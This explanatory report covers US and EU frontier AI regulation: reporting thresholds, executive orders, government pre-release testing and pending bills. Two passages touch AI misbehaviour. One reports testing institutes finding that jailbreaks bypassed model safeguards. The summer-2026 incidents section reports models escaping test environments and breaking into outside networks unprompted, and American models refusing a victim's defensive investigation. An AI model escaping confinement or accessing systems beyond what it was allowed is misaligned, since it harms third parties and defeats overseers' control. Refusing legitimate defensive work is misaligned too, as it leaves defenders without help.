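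The fines are small for companies of this size, and better suited to punishing a missing report than to deterring a profitable release. If the chance of detection is one in four, a $1 million fine outweighs only gains below $250,000, and New York's $3 million fine only gains below $750,000. Releasing a leading model early could earn far more. SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of at least $10 million on a model that cost $100 million to train, though only for violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat. However, a company may fear the publicity of a state prosecution more than the fine, and one course of conduct may involve several violations.

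### Federal attempts to override the states

Opponents of the state laws argue that developers can't reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules, and that a model sold nationwide should be subject to one national standard. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove this provision. Supporters of the state laws had objected that Congress was offering no federal protections in exchange.

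In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws that his administration considered burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states, or that it conflicts with a federal statute. The second argument is difficult to make while Congress has not passed a statute on frontier models.

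The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, would override some state laws but, unlike the ten-year ban, would also impose federal duties. These include the outside audits that California dropped after the veto of SB 1047. Congress had not enacted it by December 2026, and California's law remained in force.

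## The US executive order of October 2023

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. Most of the order instructed federal agencies about their own work, but Section 4.2 required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government. This requirement was binding for almost fifteen months, although Congress passed no law on frontier models.

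### What developers had to report

An executive order must rest on powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute. Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that industry could supply the armed forces. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) outlines the Act's three remaining parts. Title I lets the president give government orders priority, Title III pays for new production capacity, and Title VII contains general provisions. Biden relied on Title VII, which lets the president demand information from any person when it is needed to administer the Act, including for studies of what American industry can contribute to national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

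The Commerce Department had 90 days to start collecting three main kinds of information from developers:

- **Training:** what the company was training or planned to train, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model's weights, and what prevented their theft.
- **Red-teaming:** how the model performed in tests, and what the company had done about the results. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, this meant any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing events, and self-copying.

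The Commerce Department could now demand the results on dangerous capabilities that the White House commitments had let companies withhold.

The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests did not exempt it. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical criteria, the order required reporting for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

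Section 4.2 made reporting mandatory, but it did not require developers to get approval or their models to pass a test. It did not clearly require testing either, since before NIST issued its guidance, a company that had run no tests had no results to submit. The order therefore fell well short of the licence that Altman had requested in May.

### Calculating the threshold

Developers can estimate the computation needed to train a language model with a simple rule:

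training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25 and the developer would not have to report anything, although the two models would probably be almost equally capable. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is far below the American threshold but above the 10^25 at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

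*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) lists outside estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. By these estimates, a developer could have trained a model with four times the computation of GPT-4 without having to report it. The threshold was meant for the next generation of models, as was the licence Altman had proposed.

The order also required owners of large computing clusters to report their location and total computing power. It covered clusters in a single datacentre, with fast connections between the machines, that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days, but real training runs are slower, so a month is more likely. *The AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the top speed of Nvidia's H100 chip as 1,979 trillion operations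 per second, which implies a cluster of about 50,000 chips. That speed depends on a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and without it the cluster would need about 100,000 chips.

### Why computation, and why it misleads

A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, from the number of chips and how long they will run, but it learns what the model can do only during or after training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a rule based on computation affects these few large companies and not most of the industry.

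But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls computation "a very imperfect proxy for risk", less direct than capabilities, which are themselves imperfect. It recommends using computation as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and approves of the order for mainly doing so. This defence is reasonable when the only consequence of crossing the threshold is a report, because the developer of a harmless model above it only has to do some paperwork. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because the government may never hear of it.

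Such models are likely because developers keep finding ways to do more with less computation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, optimisation and new model designs as ways to do this. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4, which DeepSeek-V3 outperformed on many tests.

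A developer can also shift computation from training to use. A model that reasons at length or tries many answers before choosing one can solve harder problems than its training alone would suggest. In an illustrative example, *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in a model that works longer on each answer. The order's threshold did not count computation during use. A developer can also stay below the threshold by fine-tuning a smaller model or building on parts of existing ones.

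A fixed threshold also covers more companies as chips get cheaper, so the order directed the Commerce Department to update the criteria regularly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 5% chance of more than 148.

### Overreach or too little

Republicans in Congress objected to the order's legal basis within weeks. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent because he had not used it to speed up environmental permits for chip production, Axios reported in *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). In February 2024, the attorneys general of twenty states wrote to the Commerce Department that the Act lets the government promote production, not act as gatekeeper for a new technology.

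The two sides argued the question at a House hearing on 21 March 2024, recorded in *White House Overreach on AI* (House Oversight Committee, 2024). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, objected that the United States led the world in AI, so there was no threat to its supply, and that reports would not increase production even if there were. He also said the Act could not be used to bypass Congress, which was considering 28 bills on AI.

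Chilson's first two objections would be strong against an order under Title I or Title III, but they are weaker against the power Biden used, because the Act expressly allows studies of industrial capability and does not require a shortage first. The Commerce Department also had a plausible defence purpose. Arms manufacturers were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and safe from theft. A single survey would fit that purpose well, but permanent reporting on every future frontier model is harder to justify as a study and looks more like the regulation Chilson described. No court settled the matter before the order ended.

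Some criticism at the hearing exaggerated what the order required. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute said developers had to submit to government-run red-teaming, but section 4.2 asked only for test results. The subcommittee's chairwoman, Nancy Mace, had a better point about security. She noted that hackers had broken into the Commerce Secretary's email account the year before, and the department was now asking for some of the industry's most valuable secrets. The Defense Production Act generally forbids officials to publish such information, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal it.

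Defenders of the order blamed Congress for failing to legislate. Gerald Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said that the current Congress had passed 31 laws, half of them to name post offices, and that none of the 28 AI bills had become law. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said that Biden had used the Act because Congress had not legislated, and urged members to do so. Their argument explains why a president might want to act, but Congress's failure to pass a law does not expand the president's powers under an existing one.

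Supporters of licensing thought the order did too little. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework would have let a regulator refuse a licence. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* similarly proposes that only developers who submit to oversight should be allowed to train potentially dangerous models, and suggests making access to the newest chips depend on taking part. Biden could not have created a general licensing system under a power to collect information. The government would have needed authority from another law to stop a release because of a worrying report.

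### The proposed rule and the revocation

On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to the developers it had identified. It proposed a permanent system on 9 September, in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

The proposal appeared in full two days later as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Every quarter, a company would notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions about security, weights and red-teaming, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm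 this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

The draft also made the threshold more precise by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. If developers could count the pair as one, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would total only 5.1 × 10^25 operations and fall below the threshold. For clusters, the department excluded any speed gained by skipping zeros. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one datacentre, so an owner could no longer avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between two linked sites.

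The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the model threshold was higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the new reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, which is some eight weeks' work for one employee. This is a small burden for a company that can afford a training run above the threshold, so the serious objections concerned legal authority and secrecy rather than the workload.

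The public had until 11 October to comment, and the department had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. He revoked Biden's order that day, as the White House confirmed to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). Three days later he issued another order, published by the Federal Register (2025), telling officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

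The duty to report future training runs and test results ended with the order, and the proposed rule lost its basis. Laws in California and New York still use the threshold of 10^26 operations.

### How an order differs from a statute

The order's main advantage was speed. The government was questioning developers within three months, while the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, announced seven weeks before the order, never became law. But a president who acts alone can use only the powers that earlier Congresses granted, and a successor can revoke the order just as quickly, whereas repealing a federal statute normally takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature. Companies therefore have less reason to build a costly reporting system for a rule that may not survive the next election. A later president could revoke Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing just as easily.

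The Defense Production Act remained available, and Trump's administration soon considered using it much more forcefully. In February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke it against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, judged that Hegseth probably meant Title I, which can compel a company to accept and perform contracts. He noted that Republicans had criticised Biden's far milder reporting duty as overreach. Chilson had warned in 2024 that Biden's order contained no principle to limit later uses of the Act. A law on frontier models could set such limits by defining what the government may demand and for what purpose.

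Biden's reporting duty also depended on the Defense Production Act, which has always needed periodic renewal. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the provisions exempt from expiry, and the power to demand information is not among them. The reporting duty would therefore have lost its legal basis during the lapse even if Biden's order had still been in force.

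In September 2026, Trump said that the Act and existing security laws already gave the government power over AI threats, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. By then, Congress had extended the Act only to 11 December. In April, a House committee had voted 41 to 0 for a bill to renew the Act for five years and limit the use of Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, but in August the Senate still had no matching bill.

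## Government testing before release

Biden's October 2023 order gave the US government a right to the results of developers' own tests, but not to the models. Two days after he signed it, governments and companies met in Britain to discuss having officials test models themselves before public release, which raised the question of whether officials could also block a release. Several leading developers have since agreed to early testing. Congress has not given any agency a general power to block releases, although in June 2026 the Trump administration forced two models off the market by other means.

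### The Bletchley summit and the first testing institutes

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but left each country to set its own rules.

The agreement on testing came from a smaller meeting on the second day, held without China. Ten governments, the EU and companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI agreed that governments should have a role in testing the next models for dangers to national security, safety and society, before and after release. Sunak argued that companies should not "mark their own homework". But the British government published the outcome only as a statement by the chair.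 The statement did not oblige any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date, and it gave nobody the power to delay a release.

Britain had set up a taskforce for this work earlier in 2023, with £100 million, and had begun hiring researchers from universities and AI companies. Sunak now turned it into the AI Safety Institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American institute the same week, as part of NIST, and Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. Neither institute could require companies to provide models for testing, so both relied on companies to volunteer them. Both governments later dropped "safety" from the names. The British body became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

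### The dispute over early access

Companies were slow to let the British institute test their models before release. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted the institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take, and what would happen if it found a problem. In April, Politico reported that Google DeepMind had given the institute some access before a full release, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not.

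The companies had practical objections. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that his company was working with the institute but that testing before release was hard to put into practice. A developer may keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so officials can test a version that customers never use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not go through a separate procedure in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

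The companies had never agreed to precise terms, so it is hard to say they broke a promise. But almost six months after it opened, the institute still could not count on seeing a leading model before the public did. In May it published results for five models that companies had already released. Simple tricks could get past the safeguards of all five, but the institute identified the models only by colours such as red and purple, so readers could not tell whose they were.

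Access improved that summer. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June. On 29 August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to their major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Publicly known jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) succeeded in most of the American institute's tests of Claude's safeguards. The institutes published this result on 19 November, four weeks after Anthropic released the model. The United States extended the scheme on 5 May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

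### What a legal duty would add

A company that invites testers decides how much access to give them. With the shallowest access, testers use the model as customers do, typing requests and reading the answers. This tests the model together with its safeguards, so it can miss abilities hidden by the model's refusals. Deeper access might mean a version without refusals, permission to fine-tune the model, or the model's weights.

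A statute can specify what a developer must provide. In July 2026 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill that would require developers to provide a model's weights and the files and software needed to run them, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). An agency holding several companies' weights would be a tempting target for spies. Nancy Mace had made the same point about the much less sensitive reports under Biden's order.

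A law can also guarantee a minimum time for testing, whereas a company that tests voluntarily can shorten the period when a rival announces a launch. The periods set in proposals from 2025 and 2026 ranged from three to six and a half weeks. That is enough time to run many automated tests of hacking ability, but too short for a long biological trial in a laboratory, like the one Anthropic supported.

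In a voluntary scheme, the company can decline a test or keep a subject out of the agreement. An agency with legal authority could choose the tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train a model to pass them. But secrecy prevents outside researchers from discovering that a test is poor. Publishing the results after release, as the two institutes did in 2024, is a reasonable compromise if the company cannot veto the report.

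The largest difference is the power to delay a release. Without it, officials who find a serious danger can only warn the company. A warning may often be enough, since a developer that ignored one and then caused an accident would have trouble defending itself in court, but a company that disagreed with the finding could still release the model. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict them, but American law has no equivalent. Officials would also need a standard for deciding when to delay a release, and Guha and colleagues found that researchers could not yet supply one.

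### The executive order of June 2026

Trump's administration revoked Biden's order, but it changed course after Anthropic limited the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Anthropic did so because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's announcement alarmed officials in Washington, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

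On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days for two tasks. They were to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework that would let a developer do three things:

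1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", with protection for the company's secrets.
3. Choose, together with the government, which partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The thirty days are a maximum, so a company that offered three days would still be taking part. The period also ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be weeks or only shortly before the public does. Because the benchmark measures hacking, a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help design a pathogen would fall below the threshold. The order therefore covers much less than the first White House commitments, which listed biological, chemical and other dangers.

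Trump's order, unlike Biden's, offers officials access to the models, but it imposes no requirements. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a mandatory licence unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorised it.

### How the government stopped two models

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used existing export control law to direct Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including access by the company's own foreign employees. Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those inside the United States.

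Five Democratic senators described the episode in an August letter, which Sen. Mark Warner's office published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours. The department did not disclose its security concern, which later accounts described as a narrow jailbreak. The department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after eighteen days.

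OpenAI then confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

The government can evidently stop a model, but export control is a clumsy way to do it. The directive did not mention Americans, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A company that verified its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, even if the danger was that an American criminal would misuse the model.

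Commentators with different politics thought the government had created a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argued that the June order had established an involuntary approval system, and cited the cases of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 as proof. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The description fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5, which the government suspended after Anthropic had released it. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 before general release, two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Under a real licensing system, however, both companies would have known what they had to prove.

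The senators accepted that the administration might have had good security reasons for the suspension, but warned that businesses would turn to Chinese models if officials could withdraw American ones without notice or published criteria. They noted that the share price of one Chinese developer roughly doubled after the suspension. This is weak evidence, since share prices move for many reasons and reflect investors' hopes rather than customers' choices. The argument that businesses need to plan is stronger, because a hospital or bank can hardly build its systems on a model that may become unavailable for eighteen days.

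### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), and went through it with company staff on 4 August. They did not publish it. Only companies taking part in the process would receive the details, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

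Some of the framework's contents leaked. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Three people also told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett that the framework excludes open models, which the reporters noted did not yet match the best American closed ones (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026).

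The best argument for exempting open models is that they are less capable than closed ones. The exemption also spares small developers and academics the burden that critics of licensing feared in 2023. But early testing matters most for open models, because nobody can recall them after release. If they catch up with today's closed models, the framework will not cover the releases that are hardest to undo.

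Secrecy also affects competition, because a large developer that has read the rules can plan its tests and launch around them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported complaints from smaller laboratories that the government might be giving their bigger rivals a head start. By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). People in 2023 had worried that firms would use a costly licence to shut out competitors, but here the incumbents gained an advantage from a voluntary scheme because they had seen its rules.

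The government has good reason to classify the test questions, and perhaps the threshold, because foreign intelligence services could learn from them what the NSA considers dangerous. But it could publish the procedure without revealing any of the tests: who decides, how long they have and how a company can answer a finding against it. The five senators asked for this information within 30 days.

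The White House had still not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, or by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner also calls it an open question whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the British institute could lose the early access it struggled to get in 2024.

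### The incidents of summer 2026

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without being told to. By early August, Nolan reported, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that models had breached outside systems during testing. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products might threaten human survival. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the two senators behind the 2023 licensing plan, cited the incidents when they demanded a vote on a newer bill. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). At the end of the month, Trump and the companies included controls against such break-ins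 in their accord.

The incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of a model, but a government test shortly before release might not have prevented them. The models caused the damage while the companies were still testing them, so a 30-day period before release may begin too late. Rules on how companies test models and use them internally would address the problem more directly. A duty to report incidents quickly would too, because other developers could then check their own test environments.

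According to the senators' letter, the company that OpenAI's models had broken into used a Chinese model to investigate, because American models kept refusing the work. Stricter safeguards may hinder defenders as well as attackers if they cannot tell the two apart.

### Bills for compulsory testing

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law and would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Nobody could release such a model, even as open source, unless its developer followed the programme's rules for taking part. A violation would cost $1 million a day, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

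This bill is narrower than the licensing scheme the two senators outlined in 2023. It bans release only by developers that stay out of the programme, so a company can comply by taking part, whatever the tests find. The fine would amount to $365 million over a year, far more than the fines in the state laws.

Warner's July bill, the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act, would give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before it went on sale. The bill defines covered models by what they can do, or could do after modification, and leaves the detailed tests to a new board at NIST. The NSA's guidance to the developer would not be binding. King & Spalding point out that the bill does not specify what happens if the NSA fails to finish in 21 days or if the company disputes a result.

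A company that denied access would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day it sold the model without the NSA's guidance. At that minimum, launching three weeks early would cost $2.1 million, which a leading developer might gladly pay. A developer might even avoid the fine, because the attorney general would first have to give it seven days to comply. It could perhaps launch, wait for the notice and then hand over the model.

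The FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies mainly on independent auditors, but it would also give the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes two stages. The secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed.

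This power covers internal use, so it could apply to a model that escaped during testing. It also does not restrict ordinary releases. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form (U.S. House, *The Frontier Act*, 2026). This addresses Guha and colleagues' comparison of chatbots to Wikipedia.

In September, Warner proposed a stricter version, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security, according to Roll Call's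 *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

| Measure | Access for the government before release | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | None |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Compulsory testing programme | No release unless the developer takes part |
| Warner's bill of July 2026 | At least 21 days | None; the developer may ignore the guidance |
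| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Independent auditors examine the developer instead | Emergency suspension for 45 or 90 days |
| Warner's bill of September 2026 | At least 45 days | Enforceable standards set by a new board |

### The bill blocked in September

On the 29th, while Trump was meeting technology executives at the White House, Warner asked the Senate to pass his September bill. He used unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. No votes were counted, so it is unclear how many senators supported the bill.

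Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, questioned whether companies heading for the largest stock market flotations in history would regulate themselves rather than maximise their value. Warner said the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that he had not met a senator of either party who thought Congress should do nothing. Hawley, a Republican, argued for compulsory national security tests in a newspaper article the same day.

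A coalition of twenty organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, had written to Senate leaders two weeks earlier. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they acknowledged that companies had made progress on transparency, but argued that companies decide how much access to give when access is voluntary. They wanted the government to set the standards and independent evaluators to examine the models. The summer's disclosures partly support their argument. Companies did report incidents voluntarily, but the public cannot know how many they withheld.

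Cruz objected that the bill would give the proposed board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to address the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. The Commerce Department's suspension of two products in June, without a published reason, lends some support to his worry about concentrated authority. A statute could make such action harder by requiring written findings, time limits and appeals. The suspension took place without a law on frontier models, so companies are not protected from such action when Congress does not legislate.

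The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that if developers need government approval to earn revenue, an administration can demand concessions in return. The first might be reasonable, but later ones could restrict free speech. The institute compares this with China, where the state decides what AI products may say. The danger is greatest when officials can refuse a release for any reason. A law that limited them to specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons, would make such demands harder, although an official could still delay an unrelated approval to pressure a developer.

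American courts might also object, because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to forbid speech before publication, a restriction lawyers call prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that an agency would be imposing a prior restraint if it restricted the release of an open model or customers' access to a closed one. They think the amendment probably protects algorithms but not a model's weights, so a carefully written law might survive. A law requiring developers to show officials a model is probably easier to defend than one allowing officials to block it.

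Other Republicans opposed legislation more generally. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise a bill. Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. He replied "Because they're outstanding people" when a reporter asked why the companies should be trusted to regulate themselves.

### The talks on a duty of care

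Cruz was also negotiating his own bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators had discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators also wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws.

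A duty of care comes from negligence law, which requires people to take the precautions a reasonable person would. Applied to AI, it would mean Congress did not have to write tests into a statute that might soon be out of date. If a new danger appeared, a reasonable developer would have to test for it without waiting for an amendment. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance what a regulator or judge will consider reasonable for a technology with so little history. Companies might find that harder to plan for than a fixed 45-day test. The power to block releases would make the uncertainty a bigger problem, unless the law also specified what proof was sufficient.

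Overriding state laws may be the harder political problem. Cruz regards a single national standard as part of any deal. The September coalition wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed, and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. A federal duty of care with a power to block would be stricter than California's law, which lets developers set their own limits. If the final bill kept the override but lost the power to block, supporters of regulation could end up with weaker rules than they had before.

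By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the two parties had not agreed on the text and that his committee could not take up a bill until after the election. A bipartisan group of four senators had proposed a more modest measure, under which the FTC would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Kennedy, who had asked the 2023 witnesses which rules they preferred, was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

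Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that Warner promised on 1 October to keep pressing for his bill, but expected Congress not to return until after the 3 November elections. Congress had enacted none of these bills by early December. Any it does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

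## The dispute over foundation models in the EU AI Act negotiations

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves under the EU's AI Act, with no penalties at first. They made the proposal less than three weeks before the last planned round of negotiations. EU legislators had argued about these models for two years, and the new dispute endangered the whole bill because the European elections of June 2024 would soon interrupt their work.

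The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, have to agree on one text to pass an EU law. Each first adopts its own version. They then negotiate with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

### The Council's text of December 2022

The Council first exempted general-purpose systems, in its draft of November 2021, but changed course the next spring. France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, drafted requirements for these systems and discussed them with the other governments in May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*.

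The governments settled on their version on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A general-purpose system that customers might put to a high-risk use would have to meet some of the requirements for high-risk systems. DLA Piper's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explained that the Commission would specify which ones later in an implementing act, after studying the systems' effects and what was technically possible. An implementing act is a detailed rule that the Commission adopts under powers in an existing law. A developer could avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith.

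Business groups objected to the Council's text for two reasons. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry's association, said that legislators were leaving the central question to officials. It had a point, since no developer could have worked out its duties from the text. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, thought that broad rules for general-purpose systems contradicted the Act's method of sorting AI by the risk of each use.

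### Parliament's Article 28b

The Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache led the bill through Parliament. In March 2023 they proposed to classify as high-risk any system that could write complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that were "not risky at all".

Parliament dropped the idea and wrote separate duties for foundation models in a new Article 28b. It adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament recorded. The article applied to every foundation model, including open ones. Before release, a developer would have to:

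- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts;
- check whether its training data were suitable and biased;
- test the model's performance and security;
- give documentation to companies that build on the model;
- register the model in an EU database.

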